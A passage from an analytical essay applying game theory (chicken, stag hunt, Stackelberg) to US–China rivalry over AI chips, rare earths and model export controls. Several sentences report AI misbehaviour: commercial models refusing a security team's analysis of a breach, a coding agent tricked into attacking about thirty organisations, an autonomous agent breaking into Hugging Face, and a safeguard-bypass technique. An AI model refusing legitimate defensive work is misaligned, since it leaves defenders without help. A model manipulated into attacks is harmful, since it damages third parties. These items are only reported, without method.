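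The US armed forces are exposed too. Chatham House's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (2025) cites two of the seven as examples. Dysprosium helps the electric motors in F-35 fighters withstand heat, and yttrium is essential for jet engines, precision lasers and high-frequency radar. A cut-off might even slow American AI. Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, note that China mass-produces the transformers that data centres need and has a strong market position in gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors.

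China could lose much more than AI chips. Natalucci and Rebucci cite assessments that China is probably still five to ten years away from making its own chip-design software or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Washington in 2025 briefly restricted design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. A Chinese export ban would also hurt Chinese manufacturers. Camba (2026) explains in *The Burn and the Choke* that traders hold back stock when they expect shortages, so prices rise at home as well. The Chinese benchmark price for one important magnet material rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

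### When RAND's race becomes chicken

RAND's model rules out a game of chicken because matching a rival that accelerates improves a country's odds without adding to the shared cost c. With the earlier numbers (A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.2 and c = 10), matching raises its expected payoff by 18.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that chicken could still arise if the slower country were more likely to win and second prize were larger than first, but their own payoffs don't support this. If accelerating makes a country more likely to come second, and second place is worth more, matching a fast rival is still the better choice.

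The game can change if the harm is greater when both countries act, as in the earlier example of two reckless racers. Let d be the additional harm to each country that occurs only when both restrict. Abraham and colleagues don't model this harm, so the table below extends their work. As before, it replaces accelerating with restricting and keeps c at 10.

| What the countries do | Payoff to this country | d = 0 | d = 18 | d = 30 |
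|---|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts alone | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Both share | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The other restricts alone | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Both restrict | 60 − d | 60 | 42 | 30 |

Against a rival that restricts, a country gets 42 by sharing and 60 − d by restricting. At d = 18 the two are equal. Once d exceeds 18, sharing is better, and the payoffs have the order of a game of chicken. Restricting against a rival that shares still pays, because 78 is more than 70. In general, the game is chicken if

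c < (0.5 − x)(A − B) < d.

For the game to be chicken, the losses from one side's restrictions must be small enough to make restricting tempting, but the losses when both sides restrict must exceed the advantage the restrictions protect. If c were also above 18, each country would do best to share regardless of what the other did, and there would be no conflict.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize, rising from 18 to 48 if A is 200 instead of 100. Someone who expects the first country with very powerful AI to gain a lasting advantage can therefore accept the IEA's estimates and still think the United States should hold out. If they expected the runner-up to catch up within months, a much smaller d would be enough to convince them that it shouldn't.

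The quantity d includes only the harm that a country could avoid by giving way. If China cut off rare earths completely even when the United States sold it chips, American factories would close either way, and the United States would gain only the chip revenue by selling. The chicken view therefore assumes that a government that gives way faces a limited restriction, such as slow licensing, while one that holds out faces a complete cut-off. This is plausible if each side uses its controls to bargain, but less plausible if each side mainly wants to weaken the other.

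### How often the two sides would collide

The payoffs in chicken don't determine which country will give way, so each could easily expect the other to do so, and both would end up restricting. The mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random with certain probabilities, gives an idea of how often this might happen.

In the basic chicken table, suppose that China restricts with probability q. The United States' expected payoff is 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q if it shares and 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q if it restricts. These are equal when q is one half. The same calculation applies to China, so each restricts half the time and both restrict a quarter of the time.

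If the payoff from a collision falls from 0 to −2, and China restricts with probability q, the United States can expect 4 − 6q from restricting and 3 − 2q from giving way. These are equal when q is one quarter. Each side now restricts a quarter of the time, and they collide one time in sixteen. Because a collision is worse, both restrict less often, and each side's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.5. Nuclear deterrence rests on a similar argument.

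A collision deters much less if it is only slightly worse than giving way. In the extended RAND model, each side restricts with probability 8/(d − 10), where a higher d means a worse collision. At d = 20, just above the threshold, each side restricts 80% of the time and both restrict 64% of the time, so an observer might reasonably mistake the game for a prisoner's dilemma. At d = 50, each side restricts 20% of the time and both restrict only 4% of the time.

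These probabilities shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Löchel and Tang (2024), in *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, leave random strategies out of their model of the rivalry because states are very unlikely to make such important decisions by chance. It is more realistic to treat the probability as a measure of how unsure each government is about the other. But each side's probability still depends on the other side's payoffs, since it has to leave the other indifferent. If a collision became worse only for China, the United States would therefore restrict less often in equilibrium, and China would carry on as before. In practice, Washington would more likely press harder and Beijing become more cautious.

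### Commitment and brinkmanship

A government in a game of chicken wants to convince the other that it won't give way, so that the other backs down. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the classic account of how to do this, argues that a bargainer can gain by visibly and irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice.

He imagined a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes a binding $5,000 bet with somebody else that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

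In the chicken table, if the United States had truly bound itself to restrict, China would get 1 for sharing and 0 for restricting, so it would share. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks which party could still have prevented an accident. Once a driver has sped up until he can no longer stop, only the other driver can prevent a crash. The danger is that both sides may bind themselves. Schelling described two bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each unaware that the other has already signed, and end up bound to positions that rule out a deal.

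Governments differ in their ability to make such commitments. If a US president is free to negotiate, foreign governments may simply wait for a concession. But if Congress has fixed the American position by law and clearly won't meet again in time to change it, the president can't concede and the other side knows it. By this standard, the chip controls are a weak commitment, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can loosen them without a vote in Congress. Public opinion can also keep a government from conceding. Schelling noted that a democracy and a totalitarian state may differ in their ability to use public opinion this way, but he didn't say which had the advantage.

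A government can also protect a policy by refusing to discuss it. Schelling's example was a negotiator whose instructions cover only tariffs on cheese and cars, so the other side cannot bring a threat about some other tariff into the talks. According to CSIS, the United States long adjusted its export controls in response to security risks, never as part of a trade deal. Once Washington began trading them for concessions in 2025, adversaries and allies had reason to doubt that any control was fixed. In a game of chicken, this doubt weakens the US position, because a rival who thinks a control is negotiable will hold out for a better offer.

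This helps explain why both governments prefer to suspend rules rather than repeal them. The Affiliates Rule will return on 10 January 2027 unless the bureau acts, so the United States can carry out the threat by doing nothing. If the rule had been repealed, officials would have to write a new one, and Beijing could reasonably doubt that they would. Suspension also makes it easier to back down. Schelling observed that a bargainer who concedes needs an excuse, or the other side will assume that his earlier commitments were a sham. A government that suspends a rule for a year can say it has given nothing up. But the bureau has already extended the suspension once, and each extension makes the automatic return a little less threatening.

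Some threats are too damaging for anyone to believe that a government would deliberately carry them out. In later work, Schelling developed brinkmanship as an answer to this problem. A government raises the risk of a disaster and leaves part of the outcome to chance, instead of threatening to cause the disaster deliberately.

Suppose China believes that the United States will give way if China holds out, but that there is a probability r that the dispute gets out of control first. With the payoffs in the chicken table, China can expect 4(1 − r) by holding out and 1 by giving way, so it should hold out if r is below 75%. If a collision is worth −2 instead of 0, the limit falls to 50%. The size of the payoffs therefore matters here as well as their order, and the government that can bear more risk has the advantage.

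Export licensing suits this tactic. An official can slow approvals without announcing an embargo, and nobody knows in advance which factory will run out of parts first. The plants that closed in spring 2025 did so under a licensing system, and the IEA found that exports recovered once China granted licences.

### Economic mutually assured destruction

*Mutually Assured Disruption* (Christensen, 2023), an article on globalisation and the dangers of decoupling, adapted its title from "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War phrase for nuclear deterrence. In August 2026, Natalucci and Rebucci applied the idea to chips and rare earths under the name "economic mutually assured destruction". In their account, the United States and China can each do the other serious economic damage, and this stops both from breaking off trade completely. The weaker side doesn't need equal power, only the ability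 to do more damage than the stronger side is willing to bear.

They contrast this with a world in which only Washington has real leverage, and derive three predictions from each.

| | If only Washington has real leverage | Under economic mutually assured destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The United States escalates and China accommodates it | Both escalate and show comparable power to retaliate |
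| Outcome | Chinese retaliation remains symbolic | Both stand down, but keep their controls ready |
| What companies discuss | Only American restrictions | Chinese restrictions as well as American ones |

Natalucci and Rebucci argue that the escalations and truces of 2025 support the first two predictions. Each government matched the other's measures, then suspended its own without revoking its legal powers. They compare this to "keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch".

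For the third prediction, they used earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. They measured what share of the discussion of export restrictions concerned American technology controls and what share concerned Chinese rare-earth controls. The American controls dominated from 2019 until late 2024. Chinese controls then became prominent, and by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

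This is good evidence that companies no longer see export controls as a purely American weapon, but weaker evidence of which game the governments are playing. Managers talk about threats as well as actual losses, so they could still discuss a control at length on an earnings call after China had announced and then suspended it. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would also both impose controls, and companies would discuss both sets. The mutual stand-down is stronger evidence of chicken, but patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can also agree to one.

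The theory also needs a believable threat of retaliation, which the basic game of chicken doesn't supply. Mutual sharing isn't an equilibrium in that game, because each side would rather restrict while the other shares. If the United States restricts first, China gets 0 by retaliating and 1 by putting up with it, so a threat to retaliate isn't believable on its own. For both to hold back, each must have convinced the other that it would retaliate even at a loss. Restricting would then bring 0 instead of the 3 from mutual sharing, so neither would start. Schelling saw why a government might want to commit to retaliation it would hate to carry out, since it won't have to if the threat works.

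A reputation for retaliating can provide this commitment. Luck and Gray found that since passing its Export Control Law in 2020, China had often answered American measures with mineral controls within days. A government that always retaliates may sometimes lose more than a dispute is worth, but it makes its next threat easier to believe.

Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", in which crises recur and de-escalate without a lasting settlement. The arrangement could end if the United States no longer needed Chinese rare earths or if China could make chips comparable to Western ones. They consider both unlikely for several years, but think an unexpected technical advance or contradictions in either government's policies could end the arrangement sooner. In the meantime, they expect competition to shift to subsidies, technical standards, talent and pressure on third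 countries.

The chicken table shows why each side would try to be the first to end its dependence on the other. Suppose China becomes able to make its own advanced chips, and its payoff from mutual restriction rises from 0 to 2. Restricting is now its best move whatever the United States does. If the United States still depends on Chinese rare earths, its best response is to share, and China gets 4. The reverse happens if the United States ends its dependence first. Mutual vulnerability may discourage a cut-off today, but it also gives each country a strong reason to invest in being able to withstand one.

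### A dilemma in trade and chicken in war

Löchel and Tang, of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management and the Stockholm School of Economics, model trade and technology as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both countries defect by restricting trade and technology, they enter a game of chicken over military confrontation. In that second game, each gets 0 if both back down. If only one stands firm, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both stand firm, each gets −10.

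Löchel and Tang make the military game sequential, so the second country sees what the first has done. If the first stands firm, the second backs down, because its payoff is then −1 rather than −10. The advantage goes to whichever country can make a believable threat first. They conclude that open war is much less likely than a "latent" conflict such as an arms race, for which they reduce each side's loss from 10 to 1. With the smaller loss, they expect both countries to take part.

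They link the games because countries that trade little with each other have less to lose by fighting. They acknowledge the opposing argument that chip controls could make war less likely by denying China military technology, but suspect that the controls might only postpone a confrontation. If they are right, the risk of war belongs in d, because it increases when both countries restrict. Even a small increase in that risk might push d over the threshold.

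The economic half of the model is less clearly a prisoner's dilemma than they say. For the contest over technology, they give China a payoff of 10 if both sides cooperate and 6 if it defects alone. China would therefore cooperate if it could count on the United States to do so, as a player would in a stag hunt. The United States gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 6 from defecting alone, so it defects. China then defects too, because it would get −10 by cooperating and −3 by defecting.

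Their account of the 2018 tariff war comes closer to chicken. In July, they estimated that each side would lose 3.4 from mutual defection and 6.8 from giving way, so China retaliated. By late September, they had raised China's loss from mutual defection to 20, partly because China sold more to the United States than it bought. China would now lose less by giving way, which they connect with the truce of December 2018. They thought the United States would still lose less by holding out (6) than by giving way (6.8), so it still had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

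Löchel and Tang call their starting numbers arbitrary, and they adjusted some of them to fit events that had already happened, so their model explains the truce but did not predict it. Still, it shows how the two countries can move from one game to the other as a dispute becomes more damaging. Licensing delays and limits on individual chips may do so little damage that both sides can keep them up indefinitely, while a complete cut-off would do enough to make one of them give way.

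### Whether chips and rare earths are comparable threats

Critics of the nuclear analogy say the two threats work very differently. A rare-earth shortage can stop a factory within weeks, while a chip shortage slows AI development over years. Camba compares the two chokepoints on durability, ease of replacement, precision, the effects of repeated use and maintenance cost, and concludes that the American one is stronger on all five. He says that rare-earth controls "burn" out because high prices bring new mines and refineries into operation, while chip controls continue to "choke" because American chips keep improving.

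American export controls are more precise than China's because they can single out a chip by its performance. According to CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, China would probably have to stop or drastically reduce exports to almost every country to hurt the United States badly. That would anger governments whose support Beijing might want and raise prices for China's own manufacturers. But Schelling pointed out that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the side making it more than the target, as long as it is believable and painful enough.

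The effect of using the rare-earth weapon repeatedly is harder to judge. Camba thinks each use weakens it by encouraging investment elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in February 2025 that each new round of Chinese mineral restrictions would probably do more damage and be harder to offset. Both could be right, since Camba describes how buyers adapt over time and Carnegie describes how China can extend its controls to more important materials. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths*, which models a game between China and the rest of the world, suggests that China may favour only temporary restrictions.

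Camba asks whose leverage would last longer if both sides pushed theirs to the limit, but the outcome of a game of chicken depends on who gives way first. A threat can win a ten-week dispute even if it will be useless in ten years. Camba accepts that the Chinese threat wasn't irrational, because it got Washington to pause the Affiliates Rule. The IEA is also less optimistic than Camba about how quickly other countries can replace Chinese magnets.

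Still, the game can change if one side's threat does more harm than the other's. Suppose d is 25 for the United States and 10 for China, because a shortage of magnets is more urgent than a shortage of chips. If both restrict, the United States gets 35 and China gets 50. A side that gives way alone gets 42, so the United States should give way if China restricts, but China should restrict even if the United States does. China is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and only the United States is in a game of chicken. Fast-acting American measures, such as the restrictions on design software and aircraft equipment, could raise China's d enough to make the game chicken for both again.

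The United States could also reduce its own d by stockpiling. Camba reports that American government stockpiles can supply some defence manufacturers for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would cost around $200 million net to operate. This is very little compared with the possible losses, and building the stockpile would take years less than building new mines and magnet plants. With a year's supply, the United States could hold out much longer, and because Beijing would know this, the stockpile might also serve as a commitment.

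## The stag hunt view: both gain if both share

If the contest over AI is a stag hunt, the two governments restrict only because they doubt each other. Nobody would have to enforce an agreement to share, since neither side would gain by breaking it.

### The case against calling it a race

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue for this view using two terms from economics. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. They describe a race as a contest for a prize that is rivalrous but not excludable. Only one side can have the prize, and the only way to keep the other side from it is to get there first.

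The owner of an AI model can exclude people from using it, as Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did when he shut Chinese users out of its GPT models. But DeepSeek lets anyone copy and run its models, and one more copy takes nothing from the people who already have one. Each extra user does use some electricity, but Babic and Wong don't think that was why Altman shut out Chinese users.

They conclude that AI is a stag hunt rather than a race or a game of chicken, and that the "stag" has two parts. One is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other, or the reckless use of AI in a war. The other is trade in chips and AI, which gives American households cheaper electronics and gives Washington influence when other countries depend on American technology.

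### How much trust sharing takes

In the basic stag hunt table, a country gets 4 if both share, 3 if it restricts alone, 2 if both restrict and 1 if it shares alone. Let p be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will share. The United States can then expect

- 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from sharing;
- 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from restricting.

Sharing is better if p is more than one half. The threshold depends on two differences between payoffs. Let G be what a country gains by sharing rather than restricting when the other shares (4 − 3 = 1), and let L be what it loses by sharing when the other restricts (2 − 1 = 1). It should share if

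p > L/(L + G).

If sharing alone is worth −2, then L is 4 and the United States has to be more than 80% sure that China will share. If mutual sharing is worth 6 instead, then G is 3 and the United States has to be only more than 25% sure. The same formula gives the 72% threshold in RAND's coordination case.

The two countries could build trust by sharing a little at a time. Splitting one large exchange into ten small ones reduces what a side loses each time the other doesn't share, and each success gives both sides a reason to raise their estimate of p. It doesn't lower the threshold, because it divides L and G equally.

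Each government must also believe that the other trusts it. If Beijing thinks that Washington's confidence that it will share is below one half, it will expect Washington to restrict, and will restrict too. Both governments could end up restricting even if both would prefer mutual sharing. Babic and Wong therefore call for international institutions to govern AI, with procedures for resolving disputes.

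### Where rivalry comes back in

Some economists reportedly use "stag hunt" for situations in which a good is excludable but not rivalrous. Such a good is usually called a club good, and the kind of good doesn't determine the game. Films on a streaming service are club goods, yet streaming companies compete for viewers. Whether a game is a stag hunt or chicken depends on how the players rank the outcomes. A long rare-earth cut-off could be the worst outcome for both countries, no matter how many people can run the same AI model.

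Chips can't be copied the way models can. An H200 in Shanghai isn't available in Texas, which is why American exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay orders at home. Countries routinely trade such goods and both gain, so this doesn't refute Babic and Wong. But the case for selling chips has to rest on those gains, not on how easily models can be copied.

Military advantage is a bigger problem for their view, because two countries can run the same model but only one can have the better model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A secret software flaw is useful to a spy agency only until its target fixes it, so an agency that shares the model may lose the advantage. Sharing can also help an opponent carry out attacks. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored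 group tricked an Anthropic coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. To add it to the stag hunt, suppose each government subtracts a fraction w of the other's payoff from its own.

| What the countries do | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts alone | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
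| Both share | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both restrict | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The other restricts alone | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

When w is 0.5, a country whose rival shares gets 2.5 by restricting and only 2 by sharing, and restricting is now the dominant choice. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma at w = 1/3. At w = 0.2 the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust threshold rises from 50% to 75%. At w = 1, each country cares only about being ahead, so the two have nothing to negotiate. An American official could therefore accept everything Babic and Wong say about the gains from trade and still restrict, if they mind a Chinese gain more than a third as much as they value an equal American one.

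Relative gains matter less for the other half of the stag, preventing mistakes, because neither country wins if a war starts by accident. The two governments have begun to cooperate on this. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two presidents agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. They did this without lifting the chip controls, so preventing mistakes doesn't seem to require free trade in chips. Babic and Wong could still answer that a trade conflict breeds mistrust, which makes mistakes more likely.

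### Why Chinese developers give models away

China shares more than the United States in one respect. Its developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough compute can download and run it. In two prominent cases, DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers they control.

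The divide between the countries is only partial. In the United States, Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model family in 2025, and the government's AI Action Plan supports open weights.

The timing of DeepSeek's R1 release doesn't fit a stag hunt, even though open release looks like sharing. A player in a stag hunt restricts if it expects the other to restrict, but DeepSeek published R1 more than two years after the first broad chip controls. A simpler explanation is that openness suits a company that is behind, whatever its rivals do. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A company that far behind gives up little by publishing its model. Publishing can win users who want low prices or want to run the model on their own machines,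 and it limits what American companies can charge.

If that is right, China might stop sharing its best models if it took the lead. By early July 2026 officials had discussed limits on foreign access to these models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 17 July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these with openness.

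In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, and *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models of that size. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and that the rules wouldn't cover technology already in the public domain. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a state-affiliated account saying that both companies soon completed the new registration and could now publish and license abroad. So Beijing still mostly shares models, but it is creating legal powers that would let it stop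 sharing them.

### The American control on models in June 2026

Washington used such a power first, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in the legal publication Lawfare, call this the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

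The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials appeared worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

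On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners, and four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic's offer included early access for federal officials to test its future models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

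The episode supports Babic and Wong's claim that AI models are excludable, but it also shows how crude the exclusion can be. To deny the models to Chinese and Russian intelligence, Washington ended up denying them to everyone who used them, including American hospitals and banks. The control lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have delayed China much. It may have helped Chinese developers instead. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the control made open weights more attractive, because no government can suddenly switch them off.

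### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Commey's welfare model asks whether withholding weights delays the right people. A laboratory already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost none. Three groups are affected:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies;
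- opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get;
- defenders, such as the many people who maintain and protect software.

If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. Both might build one, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign model, and adversaries might also steal one. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate. If that rate is λ per year, the group's chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years.

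In his illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders are expected to have a substitute. Publishing gives everyone the model at once. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing adds 39 percentage points of access for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

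That doesn't make publishing the better policy. Opportunists have few other ways to get such a model, so publishing it gives them almost its full capability. Commey also counts the value of wider access, the work of extra defenders and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. At his baseline, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both are better than keeping the model closed.

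He then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, keeping the AI model closed in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities. Widening the input ranges raised the share for closed models to 32%, and narrowing them lowered it to 8%. Nobody has measured how quickly real adversaries or defenders find substitutes, and his analysis leaves out shocks that help both at once, such as a leak. He also calculates welfare for society as a whole, so the analysis has no separate payoffs for Washington and Beijing.

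Still, it helps explain how chip controls and model controls work together. Chip controls can slow the training of Chinese substitutes. If they cut the rate at which adversaries get a substitute from 0.95 to 0.5 a year, only 39% of adversaries would have one after a year, a smaller share than among defenders, and withholding an American model would again delay adversaries more than defenders. But chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

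China's openness has also helped an American company. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

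### Why a released model can't be withheld again

A country that sells chips decides on each shipment, so it can stop selling if the buyer breaks an agreement. The buyer keeps the chips it already has, but they age, and it needs more to keep up. Access to a model on a company's servers is even easier to end, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

Once a model's weights are published, people copy them to machines all over the world, and the developer cannot delete the copies or update their safeguards. Export law has failed to stop copying before. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Chip controls can still keep some people from using a model they have downloaded, because the largest models need many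 chips to run. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

In a repeated game, a chip seller can discourage cheating by threatening to stop sales, because it can carry out that threat next month. But a developer that has published its weights can threaten only to withhold its next model.

One advantage of irreversible sharing is that it removes doubt. Washington doesn't have to guess whether DeepSeek will share R1, so for that model p is 1. In a stag hunt, the best response to certain sharing is to share, yet American developers have kept their strongest models closed. They may want the subscription revenue, which a game between two governments leaves out, but nothing in their conduct suggests a stag hunt over models.

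### Trading the controls for a slowdown

Some supporters of chip controls agree that the best outcome is for both countries to slow down. They argue that China has little reason to accept limits if it can race on equal terms, so the United States should keep the controls until it can trade them for an agreement.

RAND's numbers can illustrate how this might work. Reaching AGI first is worth 100, reaching it second is worth 40, and the danger created by a race lowers each country's payoff by 10. Suppose, leaving aside lost trade, that chip controls cut China's chance of winning the race from 50% to 20%.

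| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race without chip controls | 60 | 60 |
| Race with chip controls | 78 | 42 |
| Slowdown with even odds | 70 | 70 |
| Slowdown with the US 70% likely to be first | 82 | 58 |

With the controls in place, China would gain 28 from an even slowdown instead of 10. But the controls also make the United States unwilling to offer one, since it gets 78 from the race and would get only 70 from the agreement. It would give up its whole advantage only if the danger reduced its payoff by more than 18. Critics of the leverage argument have this problem in mind. If Washington will never trade the controls away, they restrict China but provide no leverage.

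A lopsided agreement could benefit both countries. Each would do better under a slowdown than in the race with controls, as long as the slowdown left the United States with more than about a 63% chance of being first and China with more than about 3%. Under such an agreement, Washington might lift some controls and keep others. China would have to accept that it would probably come second, and trust Washington not to restore the lifted controls once China had slowed down.

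The controls can help bring about a mutual slowdown only if Beijing knows what it would have to do to get them eased. The United States did not offer a mutual slowdown when it imposed the controls of October 2022. When it started trading controls in 2025, it wanted rare earths, not slower AI development. China could reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to keep it behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that lifting them now would give away the US advantage without restoring the trust lost over four years of restrictions. That is probably true of a sudden repeal, but a smaller concession tied to a published condition would test whether China responds.

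The United States might do better to trade access to models than chips, because it could cut off that access within hours. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. It predicts that the United States will tighten chip controls again, which Beijing would see as a breach of the October 2025 truce.

By September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House described the resulting dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. The dialogue could lead to a slowdown, but so far it hasn't required either government to give anything up.

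### What inspectors would have to show

A promise to slow down does little to reassure a country that can't check whether the other is keeping it. Inspectors would have to establish how many advanced chips each country has and where they are, including smuggled and domestically made ones. They would also have to confirm that nobody is using those chips for a training run above the agreed size, and that no laboratory is hiding a model stronger than any it has released. They would have to find a breach soon enough for the other country to respond before it fell far behind.

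Faster detection reduces L, the loss from sharing while the other country restricts. If it cut L from 1 to 0.5 in the basic stag hunt, the trust threshold would fall from 50% to 33%.

The arrangements of 2026 fall far short of this. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert. Udinmwen adds that neither government has explained how it will keep humans in charge of military AI.

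*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty technical methods that inspectors might use. Some already work. Cloud companies keep billing records of who uses their chips and for how long, and software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers got that result from operators who weren't trying to hide anything. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, though on their own they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

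The methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but its engineers built them to find faults, and a government determined to cheat could probably alter them. Ansari argues that meters needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency approaches nuclear material. China would also have to put meters in its own chips, since those in American chips wouldn't count calculations done on Huawei's.

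Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Even if work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters wouldn't be widespread before late 2031. Amodei expects the critical period to be over by 2030.

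## The substitution view: controls wear out as China replaces what it is denied

The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt all give China two moves, to restrict or to share. But China can also invest in making the chips it can't buy. If it succeeds, American controls can deny it very little even when every exporter obeys them. Strict controls may lose their effect faster than mild ones, because they give Chinese companies more reason to invest.

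### When Washington moves first

In a leader-follower game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to model competing firms. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible move, then chooses the one that leaves the leader best off after that response.

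*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (2024) applies this game to chips, with the United States as leader and China as follower. Washington can tighten its controls by degrees instead of choosing between "lenient" and "strict". The article concludes that the United States can use its present advantages to force difficult trade-offs on China, so controls don't always erode in a leader-follower game.

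Let s be the share of China's demand for advanced chips that Washington blocks, and x the share of those blocked chips that China replaces with its own. Washington gains from the chips China still lacks but loses sales, so its payoff is 10s(1 − x) − 2s. China loses s(1 − x) from the chips it still lacks and spends kx²/2 to replace the rest, where a higher k means that substitution is more expensive. China's total loss is smallest when x = s/k, so it replaces a larger share when Washington blocks more.

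| Cost of substitution (k) | Washington's best s | Share China replaces | Washington's payoff | Its payoff from a complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

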